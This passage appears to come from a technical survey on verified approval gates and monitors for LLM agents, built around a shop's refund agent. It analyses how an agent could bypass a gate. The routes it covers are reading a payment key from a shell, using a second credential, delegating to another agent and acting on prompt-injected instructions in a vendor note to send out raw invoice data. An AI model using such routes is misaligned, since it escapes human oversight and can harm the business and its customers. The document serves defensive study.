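Bindschaedler and colleagues studied the reuse of decisions by replaying 271,035 public records one after another and comparing each reused decision with the one a person had actually made. The records were 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 sections of translated Wikipedia articles and 1,447 suggestions to writers.

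| Records | Reviews avoided by reuse | Decisions that differed, as a share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reusing decisions saved little work on code, where the same context rarely came up twice. It saved a lot on writing suggestions, but about 38% of the reused decisions contradicted the recorded human decision. People evidently decide differently in contexts that the system treats as identical, either because the recorded context omits something important or because their judgement varies. Adding an automatic rule for low-risk translations made the results worse, as about 63% of the additional reviews it avoided would have ended in a different decision.

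The replay also reproduced the stored digest in all 252,386 records that had one, which confirms that the system can retrieve what it stored. The public records contain no proof of reviewers' credentials, so the researchers had to invent them. They did not run the design in a live system or compare it with an existing approval process, and the replay sent no real actions to outside services. The results therefore give some evidence about when reuse is reasonable, but they do not show how well the adapter prevents unapproved actions.

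### When the payment service does not answer

An approval that is current at the commit point can still lead to two payments if the response is lost and the adapter repeats the request. To handle failed calls, the guarded-commit design has the adapter send an identifier, called an idempotency key, with the request. If the adapter repeats the request with the same key, a payment service that supports such keys returns the first result instead of paying again.

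The key doesn't prevent a second refund if the shop gives up on the first request and asks for a new approval. The new request has a new key, so the payment service treats it as a separate refund. Looking up the first payment before sending the new request isn't enough either, because the first request may be delayed and still arrive after the look-up.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026, preprint) closes this gap by keeping the approval reserved while the outcome is unknown. Before the shop can release the approval or try again, the payment service must confirm that no payment has happened and permanently block the old request. The shop may then send one replacement under the same approval. If the service can't give this guarantee, the approval stays reserved and the system sends nothing further.

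Tong and colleagues tested the procedure in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. In 30 runs, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and completed one replacement. In another 30, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation won every time, so these runs never tested a payment that went through just before the attempt to cancel it. The researchers argue that at most one payment can go through, based on proof sketches and a search of a limited number of states, but they have no machine-checked proof.

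## From the proved model to the running software

The preceding theorems are about mathematical models of a gate, but the shop runs a program. If the program differs from the model, an unapproved refund can go out even though the theorems are true. Differences can arise in translating the policy, parsing calls, supplying facts through adapters, handling simultaneous calls, recovering from crashes, and compiling the program.

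### Where the program can differ

The gap between the proved model and the running software starts when someone translates the shop's written rules into formal ones. Sankar and colleagues' Lean version of the τ²-bench rules is 583 lines long but still doesn't cover everything. Of the 182 allowed calls that the language-model judge flagged, 69 involved behaviour the Lean policy has no rule for, such as transferring a customer to a human agent. Some of these calls broke no written rule either.

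Shivakumar and colleagues found an omission in their own policy for sending a report. The policy required the text of the message to be public, but did not require it to come from the function that strips out confidential fields. When they replayed calls that agents had proposed, the policy admitted five messages with text from another source. The monitor enforced the policy correctly, but the policy was incomplete. In Agenra's second translation step, a Python program converts the policy into data for the Lean core. If that program dropped a clause, the core would correctly enforce a policy that lacked it.

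Parsing is risky because the gate and the payment program can read the same text differently. Many programs store JSON numbers in a format that can't distinguish 9007199254740992 from 9007199254740993. If the gate reads order numbers exactly and the payment program doesn't, an approval for one order can lead to a refund for another. The agent framework also has to handle the monitor's answer correctly. Some frameworks call the monitor through a callback function that raises an error to signal a refusal. If the framework logs the error but still runs the tool, the refund goes out despite the refusal.

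Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that an approval names the whole effect it permits, but adapters can break this assumption. He tested adapters whose signed approvals contained only a version number. The services then accepted an approval for one change as permission for another, even with the monitor in place. After he changed 30 lines in the adapters so that approvals included the whole effect, the services refused all six such attempts. In another case, an adapter named the wrong effect, and the monitor blocked a change that had a valid approval.

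Agenra's proofs assume one call at a time, so they don't cover simultaneous calls. Its program enforces this assumption with a lock, but the lock covers only one instance of the monitor. If the shop started a second instance to serve more customers and loaded the same approval into both, each instance could use it once. If someone resets the monitor while a tool is running, the old call's result must also stay out of the new task's records.

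Many models have no step in which the program crashes and loses data. The Lean model of commit-time authorization assumes that the record of used reservations only grows. Restoring the payment database from an hour-old backup would violate this assumption by removing the past hour's entries. A one-second reservation would have expired by then, but a single-use approval without an expiry time could be used again. The guarded-commit design of Bindschaedler and colleagues considers a related failure, in which the outside action succeeds but its record never reaches the ledger. The next reader sees no commit, so the workflow must block further actions on the same target or ask for a new review.

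Finally, Lean's kernel checks definitions, but the shop runs the machine code that Lean's compiler produces from them. A fault in the compiler or its runtime library could change a decision without affecting any proof.

### What four systems prove and trust

| System | Machine-checked result | Code it covers | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | The monitor allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the separate formal reading of the policy and no check produces an error | The Lean evaluator that runs in the monitor | The reviewed rules, the adapter's facts, the confirmation records, the host program that intercepts and runs calls, the compiler |
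| Agenra | Quotas, origins of arguments, single-use approvals, bounded search, and comparison of old and new policies | Partly the functions in the running Lean core, partly separate models | The Python layer that translates policies, carries messages and runs tools; one call at a time; tools, content scanners and the issuing of approvals; the compiler |
| CommitGate | Every commit has one complete, current justification, and a reservation works once, for one effect | A Lean model, not the Python services | Honest issuers with unique identifiers, the monitor, the adapter's policy, signatures, clocks, and a service that checks and writes in one step |
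| Guarded Commits | None | None; a test covers the plan validator | The transaction manager, plan validator, action adapter and ledger service; the confinement of the credential to the adapter |

The gap between the proved model and the running software is smallest for LeanGuard's decision procedure, because the theorem is about the same definitions that the monitor executes. The evidence the monitor takes as input is still assumed to be correct.

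Agenra's theorems differ in which code they cover. For example, Lean has checked that the running core uses up an approval before the tool runs. The proof that relates the monitor to formulas for the Z3 solver is partly on paper. Its Lean part covers quotas and permissions, and represents all the other checks as a single yes-or-no condition. The Python layer maps the agent's references to stored values, so an error there could attach an approval to the wrong value.

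CommitGate's issuers can break the honesty assumption by accident. For example, a service would violate it by filling in the latest version of the order instead of the version that was current when the approver decided, even if it reported the latest version correctly.

Guarded Commits has no machine-checked proof. Its four conditions are precise enough to implement and test, but nobody has proved that the adapter enforces them. The guarantee also fails if an attacker controls any one of the four trusted components.

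A proof may cover only part of a design. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory that requires confirmation before outside material reaches a sensitive tool. Lean has checked the guarantees for a single user, assuming that stored content never changes and that the display is faithful. The guarantees for memory shared between users rest on written proofs. A supplement to the preprint explains how the Lean development corresponds to the design and where the two differ.

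### Faults in verified systems

Older verified software shows where such gaps cause trouble. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, files and clients | 11 |
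| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no bugs in the verified protocols, although such bugs are common in unverified systems of this kind. The proofs had therefore worked, but the systems could still crash, lose data or return wrong results. In one system, faulty encoding of requests let a client insert extra commands. In another case, a crash while the program was saving a snapshot destroyed data. An approval gate needs the same kinds of connecting code to decode calls, store used approvals and communicate with a payment service.

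The study doesn't show how common such bugs are in agent monitors, because the three systems were prototypes and the researchers searched especially at the edges of the verified code. Still, the findings are a good reason for the shop to test the adapter and the recovery procedure first.

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows that even an unusually thorough proof has a list of assumptions. Its proof connects a description of the kernel's behaviour to the C code, and for some processors a further proof extends to the compiled program, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. The seL4 project publishes the remaining assumptions:

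- The hardware works as specified.
- The small amount of assembly code is correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are trusted or restricted.

Each item is something for an engineer to check before relying on the proof. The shop could demand a similar list from a gate's supplier, with items such as "only one instance of the monitor runs" and "no backup restores a used approval".

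### Three ways to narrow the gap

**Running the proved code** avoids implementing the decision separately. LeanGuard and Agenra both take this approach. In Agenra, workflows of three to five calls took a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core, compared with 0.76 to 1.52 milliseconds with a reference version in Python. Setting up a task took about 22 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.05 with the Python version. These times are negligible next to the time a language model or human reviewer takes, so the main burden is development. Developers must write the monitor in a language that supports proofs and keep its rules simple enough to verify. Agenra's strict mode rejects policies that need custom checks in Python. A compatibility mode accepts them, but those checks then run outside the proved core.

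**A refinement proof** lets the shop keep a program in another language. A program refines a model if everything it can visibly do is also possible in the model. The proof uses a relation `R` between states of the program and states of the model. It shows that their initial states are related and that

`R(p, m) and p → p′  implies  there is an m′ with m →* m′ and R(p′, m′)`

Here `p → p′` is one step of the program, and `m →* m′` is zero or more steps of the model that produce the same visible events, such as approvals and payments. A database transaction that is one step in the model may take many steps in the program. By induction, every sequence of visible events in the program also occurs in the model, so the model's safety properties hold for the program.

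If the program pays before recording the approval as used, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment and an unused approval. A model that always marks the approval as used before paying has no matching state, so the proof fails at the faulty step. The proof can catch this fault only if the description of the program includes crashes. A gate that refuses everything also refines the model, so the shop still needs the separate check that an approved refund can go out.

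Refinement can take a great deal of work. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the proof for about 8,700 lines of C took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of tools and libraries. A payment gate would be much smaller, but a proof about ordinary Python services would also need a precise account of Python, the database and the network.

**Conformance testing** runs the program and the model on the same inputs and compares the results. It works with existing code and needs no proof about the program, but it covers only the inputs someone tries. It also needs test cases that reach unusual states and a second source of correct answers.

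Sankar and colleagues replayed the recorded histories of their τ²-bench runs in Lean and obtained the same decision in all 7,720 cases. Lean also checked each of the 1,613 policy denials as a theorem. This is good evidence that the live monitor computed what the definitions require. The replay can't reveal a mistaken fact from the adapter, because it starts from the facts the adapter supplied.

The test of Agenra on Dyad, the app builder mentioned earlier, shows why it matters what a model is compared with. Dyad had raised its quota of free messages from five to ten, and the researchers modelled the change. In 4,272 replays, the Lean core, the Python version, a separate set of equations and the effects in a database all agreed. The researchers then ran Dyad's own quota functions with a test database and a controlled clock. The results confirmed the limits for successful messages but differed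 from the model in two ways. Dyad restores quota after failed messages, as described earlier, and starts a new allowance when a time window ends. The replays missed these differences because they all followed the model's rules.

In general, this method can miss mistakes shared by the software being tested and the program that judges it. Santos-Grueiro wrote the judging program for his LangChain tests without using CommitGate, and its results matched the service's on every scripted write. But he warns that in his tests with services, the protected service and the judging program could share errors in the policy or in data encoding.

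Targeted tests can still find many faults. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for the edges of verified systems that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. For the shop, a proved core with extensive tests of the surrounding code probably gives the most assurance for the effort. A refinement proof that included the payment company's service would need source code the shop doesn't have.

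### When the policy changes

Suppose the shop raises the limit for approvals by ordinary staff from 500 to 800. LeanGuard's soundness theorem holds for every policy in its language, so the new rule needs no new proof. A result about one particular policy applies only to that policy, so if Agenra's search returned `BOUNDED_SAFE` for the old rules, the shop has to run it again for the new ones.

The shop also has to decide what happens to refunds in progress. The guarded-commit design fixes the policy version at the start of each transaction. If the shop bans refunds to new accounts at noon, a refund whose transaction began at 11:55 can still go out under the old rules. This keeps each decision consistent with the policy the reviewer worked under, but it delays the effect of an urgent ban. In one of the security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the agent OpenClaw ran a queued action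 after its owner had tightened the policy.

CommitGate can require fresh evidence instead. When Santos-Grueiro added a required review to a policy, the old justification became invalid, and a complete new one passed through the same monitor and service. His Lean proofs don't cover a policy change during a run.

A policy change can also break work that the shop wants to keep. Let `Adm(P)` be the set of call sequences, with their results, that the monitor admits under the permissions `P`. A change from `P` to `P′` preserves every workflow if:

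`Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)`

Shivakumar and colleagues showed why testing single requests is not enough. When they widened a permission, as in the example from the section on workflow checks, every request still passed when tested alone, and so did a test run that handled order 5203 first. But two of the six required workflows, both of which handled order 4417 first, no longer worked.

Agenra can certify some changes from their form alone. Adding a permission at the end of the list or raising a quota is safe for existing workflows. Swapping two neighbouring permissions is also safe if no call can match both. For other changes, Agenra compares the old and new permissions step by step, as described earlier. Python proposes a relation between the old and new usage counters, and Lean rejects it if it fails at any step, so nobody has to trust the proposal. In timing tests, Lean typically took 70 to 142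 milliseconds to check a change from its form.

The researchers' 51 test changes included all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separately written program explored every admitted sequence to find which changes preserved the declared workflows.

| Effect on declared workflows | Changes | Certified by form | Certified by a relation | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All preserved | 21 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
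| At least one lost | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Because the researchers wrote the changes themselves, the perfect separation doesn't show how well the check would handle typical maintenance. The method can also fail to certify a harmless change, so a missing certificate doesn't prove a workflow is lost. A certificate covers new tasks with one call at a time and assumes the tools return the same results under both policies. It doesn't cover tasks already in progress when the rules change.

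A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, the larger message quota lets the agent send the report again after a second approval. In a smaller set of eight policies, four changes also passed the preservation check but allowed a forbidden sequence of calls. By contrast, raising the quota for address look-ups let the agent recheck the address before sending and kept the limit of one message.

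The researchers confirmed the effects of both quota changes by running five workflows under three policies on both versions of the monitor. Each message had an unused approval for that exact message, so the approval theorem held throughout. But the larger quota removed the rule that the agent may send the report only once.

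## Tools and surroundings outside the model

Even if the shop's program matches its proved model exactly, it controls only the payments that go through it. The theorems in this field therefore depend on two conditions. Complete mediation means that every route to a consequential action passes through the monitor. Credential confinement means that only the checking component, never the agent, holds the credential for the action. For the shop, a theorem about the gate has this form:

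`every refund passes through the gate → every refund has a valid approval`

If some refunds bypass the gate, the left side is false. The implication is still true and Lean still accepts its proof, but the shop can no longer conclude that the right side is true.

Credential confinement is the practical way to get complete mediation when an outside company carries out the action. The payment company pays out for anyone who presents a valid key. If only the gate's adapter has one, every refund request must come from the adapter. If the agent can obtain the key too, the shop has to block every other way the agent could send a request to the payment company.

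This problem was less common before agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the person who approved a code merge on GitHub typically also held the session token that authorized it, so the credential tied the approval to the action. Now an agent's program may hold that credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere.

### A shell, a second key and another agent

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a general command line (a shell) so that it can sort order files, and the `refund` tool reads the payment key from a configuration file on the same machine. The agent can also read that file and use the key to send a refund request to the payment company with an ordinary shell command. This request bypasses the `refund` tool, so it does not trigger the approval gate. Mediation is incomplete because the key is not confined.

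According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network but typically run the terminal tool where it can reach the user's credentials. The researchers' own design for guarded commits requires confinement but leaves it to whoever deploys the agent, and none of their tests measures it.

Agenra has a similar limit inside a single program. It keeps the agent away from the policy and the approvals by giving it references to stored values, which the monitor recognizes by Python object identity. Shivakumar and colleagues note that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If the shop ran model-written Python in the same process as the monitor, that code could change the monitor's records.

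Even without a shell, an agent may be able to issue refunds if a second credential exists. Suppose the shop moves its payment key into the adapter, but the accounting program has another key that somebody created for monthly reports and that also permits refunds. If the agent has a tool that runs the accounting program, it can use that program to issue a refund. Confinement therefore has to cover every credential that the payment company would accept for a refund, including a staff member's open session in a browser that the agent controls. The shop can ask the payment company for a list of active keys, revoke the ones it doesn't need, and remove refund permission from the rest, except the adapter's key.

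A second agent can defeat both conditions even if the first agent has no shell and no key. For example, the finance department's payments agent needs its own key. The refund agent sends it a message asking for a correction of 60 on order 4417, and the payments agent pays. The shop's gate may have checked that message and correctly classified it as harmless. Combining the two agents' approval rules, as described earlier, prevents this only if the runtime identifies one agent as acting for the other. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore include delegation among the actions that must pass through a checked exit.

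Specialists can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had reached the systems of real organizations during security evaluations that were meant to be isolated.

### Effects that a tool does not declare

The gate can also permit an unapproved effect when both conditions hold, because the monitor relies solely on each tool's description. In Agenra, the developer declares a list of effects for each tool. The mail tool's effect, for example, is `message.send(recipient)`. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor fills in the actual arguments and checks for a permission for each effect. A call with two recipients needs two units of permission, even if the addresses are identical. If any effect lacks permission, the monitor refuses the whole call.

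These checks protect the shop only if the declaration is complete:

`actual(c) ⊆ declared(c)`

`actual(c)` is the set of effects that call `c` has, and `declared(c)` is the set that follows from the tool's description. To test what happens when `declared(c)` omits an actual effect, Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it performed, and the monitor admitted an undeclared deletion. They mention this result in one sentence and give no counts, but one case is enough to show that the theorem does not protect against a false declaration.

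The shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its tool `cancel_order(order)` declares the cancellation as its only effect, but the payment company automatically refunds the customer whenever an order is cancelled. Every refund through this tool bypasses the approval rule, even though the call passes through the gate and the key is in the adapter. Requiring approval for cancellations would help only if the reviewer knew that a cancellation also triggers a refund.

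Agenra's search for forbidden workflows can find mistakes in the permissions. The researchers tested it on 67 systematically changed versions of a policy. It found that five permitted too much, 22 blocked useful work and two did both. Another 31 left the verdicts unchanged, and seven could not be parsed. But the search takes each tool's effects from its declaration, so it can't detect an effect that the declaration omits. To find the automatic refund, the shop would have to cancel a test order and look at what changed.

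A tool that declares its effects correctly can still return false information. An Agenra policy can require an address to come from one designated lookup rather than from a customer's message. If a later lookup returns a different address, the monitor stops using that source for the rest of the task. This catches a directory that returns inconsistent addresses, but if an attacker controls the directory and it always returns the same wrong address, the monitor allows the message to go there.

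### Stopping tools with unknown effects

LeanGuard stops a tool call if the tool has no contract, or if LeanGuard can't work out the call's full effect from the contract. A contract specifies which arguments a call may have and which effects follow from them. For the DTap benchmark, Sankar and colleagues wrote and reviewed a contract for each of 199 tools.

In attack runs across six domains, LeanGuard stopped 24,461 calls, of which 3,187 (13%) used tools whose effect it couldn't fully model. The share was slightly higher in harmless runs, at 15%. Such a refusal is therefore no sign of an attack, because it depends on the tool and would affect an honest agent just as much.

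LeanGuard stopped 5,792 such calls, counting those in the medical domain, and 2,728 of them were general shell commands. A shell command can run any program, so a contract for the whole shell could guarantee very little. Another 1,143 were trades, mostly orders to buy or sell at the market price, where nobody knows the exact amount in advance. LeanGuard also stopped 44 calls to a tool named `ask_for_permission`, because nobody had reviewed a contract for it.

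It is hard to tell from this experiment how much less useful agents become when LeanGuard can't model an effect. The agents had no permission to change anything, which alone made most tasks impossible. Agents completed 1,918 harmless tasks without the guard but failed them with it, and an effect that LeanGuard couldn't model was the first obstacle in only 67 of these. Sixty of the 67 were in finance, where they made up 40% of the lost tasks. If the shop gave the agent the permissions it needed, most of the other refusals would disappear, but these would remain. An agent that trades or administers a server would probably lose many more tasks this way than the 67 suggests.

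The refund agent would lose little, because its three tools have clear effects and it doesn't need a shell. A shop whose agent relies on a shell can replace the shell with narrower tools. LeanGuard already has contracts for limited forms of two common commands, `sed` for editing text and `find` for locating files, and it stops calls outside those forms.

### Comparing the world with the log

A shop can't test a route to the payment company that it doesn't know about, but it can see the resulting payments. Metere proposes comparing what changed in the world with what the runtime recorded. The operator first chooses a set of objects to observe, such as a folder of files or the shop's payments. `D` contains every change to these objects during the run. `S` contains every record in the log that marks an irreversible action as successfully executed. The run passes if:

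`D = S`

This comparison uses only each entry's operation and target, for example "refund, order 4417". Repetitions count, so two refunds of the same order don't match a single record. The shop can take `D` from the payment company's list of transactions, which shows each refund separately.

Metere lists four failures that the comparison detects. In the table, the numbers are orders with a refund:

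| Failure | Payment company's list | Gate's log |
|---|---|---|
| A refund bypasses the gate | 4417, 5203 | 4417 |
| Somebody forges a log entry | 4417 | 4417, 5203 |
| An approved refund fails silently, and the gate records a success | none | 4417 |
| An approved refund goes to the wrong order | 5203 | 4417 |

A mismatch between records and payments shows that something went wrong but doesn't always reveal the cause. For example, a forged entry and a silent failure both leave a record without a payment.

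The first row makes the comparison valuable as a test of complete mediation. It would expose a refund sent from the shell, with the accounting key or by the other agent, because none of these routes leaves an entry in the gate's log. The shop only needs to read the payment company's records and doesn't have to know which routes exist. However, the comparison misses refunds from any account the shop leaves out, such as one with a second payment company, because they never appear in `D`.

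As defined, the comparison has a gap in the first row because `S` contains records of executions, not approvals. If a faulty runtime pays a refund without asking for approval and then correctly logs the payment, both sides still match. Metere's runtime gives the request, the decision and the execution a shared number, so the shop can close this gap by checking that every execution record has an approving decision with the same number.

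Metere names several other failures that the comparison misses. The first is an action with the right target but the wrong content. If a reviewer approves a refund of 60 for order 4417 and the shop pays 600, both sides of the comparison contain "refund, order 4417", so the run passes. For payments, the shop can fix this by also comparing the amount and the destination account. Published texts and changed files are harder, because somebody has to decide which differences matter.

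The comparison also misses data disclosed through a channel outside the observed objects. For example, an agent can read customer records and send them through such a channel without changing `D` or adding to `S`.

`D` contains everything that happened, whoever did it, so changes made outside the workflow can mislead the check. A refund that an employee issues by hand has no entry in the gate's log, so it raises a false alarm. An outside change can also hide a failure. If an approved refund for order 4417 fails silently and an intruder refunds the same order in the meantime, the two sides still match.

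### The 27,000 simulated runs

Metere tested the comparison with simulated agents that tried to delete and overwrite files. He varied the number of files from 10 to 200, the number of agents from two to eight and the number of rounds from five to 25, which gave 27 combinations. For each combination, he did 200 runs without a failure and 200 with each of the four failures, inserted halfway through the run, for a total of 27,000 runs. The comparison passed all 5,400 runs without a failure and flagged all 21,600 with one.

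The runs confirm that the program computes the comparison correctly, but they provide little evidence of how well the comparison would work in practice. The inserted faults were exactly the four kinds that the comparison catches by definition, so a correct program had to find all of them, and more runs could not make the test harder. The runs included none of the failures that Metere lists as undetectable.

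In a second test, language models from ten families wrote 4,816 hostile and 4,908 legitimate requests. A runtime with the comparison, the log and a scanner for confidential data stopped 76.3% of the hostile requests and none of the legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to model outputs that were refusals, unreadable text or harmless requests. The runtime caught every request that contained one of the four faults, but this result again covers only faults that the comparison is designed to catch. With an additional monitor for suspicious behaviour, the runtime stopped 80.2% of the hostile requests and 0.6% of the legitimate ones.

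The comparison can also reveal an unapproved refund only after the payment company lists it, and by then the money has left the shop's account. Losses can grow until the next comparison, so a shop that compares its records once a night could lose a day's worth of refunds before it notices. For tested skills, Metere's runtime repeats the comparison between rounds, which limits further damage.

### Whether approved work finishes

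The comparison can't detect an approved refund that never runs, because such a refund leaves no payment and no execution record. Safety theorems don't cover this case either. Failing to run an approved action can still do harm, for example when a fraudulent order ships because its approved cancellation never ran.

In the preprint *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two requirements. Rejected work must never take effect, even temporarily, and approved work must finish within a set number of steps, as long as it is still possible and its conditions still hold. They checked whether an action had happened by looking at the state of the business data rather than the agent's messages.

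The first test covered three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 100 retail cases each. Every case ran twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. In one of the seven failures, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and asked again about the second, although the customer had approved both. In another, the agent found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which was arguably right.

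No gate blocked rejected calls in this test, so the result of zero violations reflects how the models behaved. Rare violations are still possible, since the researchers' 95% interval for zero violations in 100 runs includes a true rate of up to 3.7% for each model.

The agent frameworks, which schedule and resume the calls, caused larger losses:

| Test | Approved work that ran | Rejected work that ran |
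|---|---|---|
| Three models, retail cases | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Workflows on the n8n platform | 59 of 59 | 4 of 59 |

CrewAI didn't run half of the approved actions because it saved the approval but didn't put the approved step back in its schedule after a pause. When Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran. The 672 runs repeat 42 source cases in different arrangements, so the 50% failure rate reflects this fault and isn't an estimate for CrewAI in general use.

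Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lost approvals when a person answered two requests in one reply. In three tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations and the person approved both together. With each of the three models tested, only one of the two cancellations ran in each task. When the person sent two separate replies, both ran. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain's LangGraph framework lost no approvals in the comparable runs that finished.

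Another framework, Agno, carried out work that was no longer authorized. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up part of the reserve, but the transfer still went out in all four runs with each model. In a second test, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. In four runs with each model, Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the message withdrawing its approval. A check at the commit point should prevent both faults. The researchers had to change the setup slightly for two models, so the models' results are not directly comparable.

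Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a platform on which users connect services in a graph. They selected 100 workflows with approval steps that looked interpretable and replayed them with stand-ins for the outside services. In 59 of them, the protected action ran after an approval and could be compared with what happened after a rejection. Four of these also performed the action after a person clicked "Reject". Three never checked which button the person had pressed; one sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow correctly followed its branch for rejections, but a step on that branch set the status to "Approved".

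The researchers chose the 59 workflows for their readable approval steps, so the four with the fault can't be used to estimate how common it is. All four passed a check that an approval step was present, but running each workflow once with an approval and once with a rejection exposed the fault.

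## What the proof says about the person who approves

Even if the shop's gate pays every approved refund and no others, the shop still relies on a member of staff to reject requests that shouldn't be paid, and none of the proofs covers her judgement.

### Approval as an unconstrained event

In the models, the reviewer is an event, `approve(i, x)`, that may occur at any time or never. The proofs put no condition on her reasons, just as they put none on the language model's. Agenra's theorem is equally true of a reviewer who checks every order, one who tosses a coin and one who clicks "Approve" without reading. It guarantees only that:

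`refunds paid ⊆ refunds approved`

If the agent can propose any refund and the reviewer can approve it, the right-hand side can contain any refund. Even with a perfect gate, the shop still pays a share `1 − c` of the harmful requests, where `c` is the share the reviewer catches, and no proof about the gate gives a value for `c`.

It would not help to add a condition such as `G(approve(i, x) → understood(i, x))`. No program can observe `understood`, so a monitor can't enforce the condition. The shop can use something observable instead:

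`G(approve(i, x) → O display(i, x))`

This formula requires the gate to have shown the refund before it accepts a decision. It could also require the refund to stay on the screen for a minimum time. Both conditions exclude some approvals that nobody could have considered, but a person can leave a window open without reading it.

### Authorization and influence

*Subjects, Not Authors* separates what an agent can do to an authorization from what it can do to the person who gives one. In its setting, companies exchange trade documents, and an agent drafts the policy that determines who may read which fields. A person approves the draft before it takes effect. `M` is the authorization state, meaning the published policies and the vocabulary they refer to, and `Σ` is the set of actions available to the agent. The paper's proposition has four conditions:

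1. Publishing is not in `Σ`.
2. The publishing interface requires an approval from a trusted service.
3. No finite sequence of actions from `Σ` produces such an approval.
4. Every agreement between companies uses the policy that the provider has stored at that moment.

Under these conditions, no sequence of the agent's actions changes `M`, and every right the agent holds was in `M` when the agent received it. This follows because the first three conditions leave the agent no way to write to `M`, and the fourth prevents it from gaining rights by negotiating over a different text.

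In the shop, `M` might contain the limit below which refunds need no human approval. The agent can't change that limit, but it can draft a proposal to raise it from 20 to 200 "to shorten the queue before the holidays", and the manager can approve the proposal. `M` then changes because of what the agent wrote, although none of the agent's actions changed it. The proposition is still true because it covers authorization, not influence.

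To see how much an approved draft could change, the researchers applied 90 edits, fixed in advance, to a sample agreement and evaluated 344,512 possible requests before and after each one. Of the 90 edits, 75 gave somebody more access or weakened a duty. Six of these left the policy text untouched and only moved a field, such as the recipient of the goods, from the class for identities to a less sensitive class. Moving one field to the public class allowed 80 requests that the policy had denied and reduced the number of fields covered by the duty to anonymize identities from three to two, even though such an edit looks to a reviewer like a label correction.

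A checker that read only the policy text passed all six edits. A second version caught them by flagging every change of class, but a flag only sends the edit to two human reviewers. The study did not measure whether people would notice an edit's effect. Because the researchers wrote the edits, the results also don't show how often agents draft harmful ones.

The paper treats the human approver as "trusted but bounded", which means honest but with limited attention. Its design caps the number of flagged drafts each approver may handle per period and makes the remaining drafts wait. In a simulation that allowed each approver 20 reviews per period, a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 companies, depending mainly on how many drafts the companies submitted. The 20-review limit was an input to the simulation, so the result doesn't show how many drafts a person can judge well.

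### Labels and endorsement

Information-flow control can narrow the influence channel. It labels each value by origin, and the result of each computation inherits the labels of its inputs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) build this into LLMbda, a small programming language for agents with an interpreter written and verified in Lean, in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. In their simplest version, `U` marks untrusted values and `S` marks secret ones. A refund amount taken from a customer's message is labeled `U`, and the payment tool can reject it.

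The main theorem is a form of noninterference. Applied to trust, it means that untrusted input, however an attacker words it, can't affect a value labelled as trusted except by preventing the program from finishing. With such a result, the shop could prove that the order number, amount and card on the approval screen came from its own database. It could also prove that the customer's text affected only the "reason" field, so the reviewer would know which field to doubt.

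The same method can't show that her decision is right. She reads the customer's untrusted text before she decides. If she were modeled like any other function, her click would carry `U`, and a gate that accepts only trusted approvals would never open. The model therefore needs a step that relabels the click as trusted, and that step has to be justified outside the proof.

Garby and colleagues' language has a construct for such relabelling, called `endorse`, but they don't model a human reviewer. Their second theorem shows that programs using `endorse` don't leak secrets to public outputs, whatever an attacker puts into the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses (with the same exception for programs that don't finish). The theorem protects confidentiality but not integrity. If the shop endorsed a false account number, the theorem would still rule out a leak of secret customer data,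 but the refund could go to the wrong account.

Two restrictions limit the damage from endorsement. Endorsement has no effect in code that runs only because of an untrusted value, so an attacker can't simply inject an `endorse`. A program can also restrict endorsed values to a fixed list. If the list has `n` values, an attacker can choose among `n` outcomes, which is `log₂ n` bits of influence. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a formal bound.

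Account numbers can't be restricted to a short list. The researchers' banking agent endorses account numbers and amounts that it reads from files, because tasks such as paying a bill require it. They argue that a user who asks the agent to pay a bill already trusts that bill, so the endorsement records this trust but "does not manufacture it". The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Without endorsement, it completed fewer of the 48 ordinary tasks, falling from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

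### A permitted action in a forbidden workflow

Labels also matter because a careful reviewer can miss a failure when the evidence isn't on her screen. In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so the reviewer approves.

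The paper calls this a cumulative authorization failure. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call itself, but a cumulative violation is visible only when someone considers the call together with earlier steps. Exact-call approval doesn't prevent this failure, because the call that ran is exactly the one the reviewer approved.

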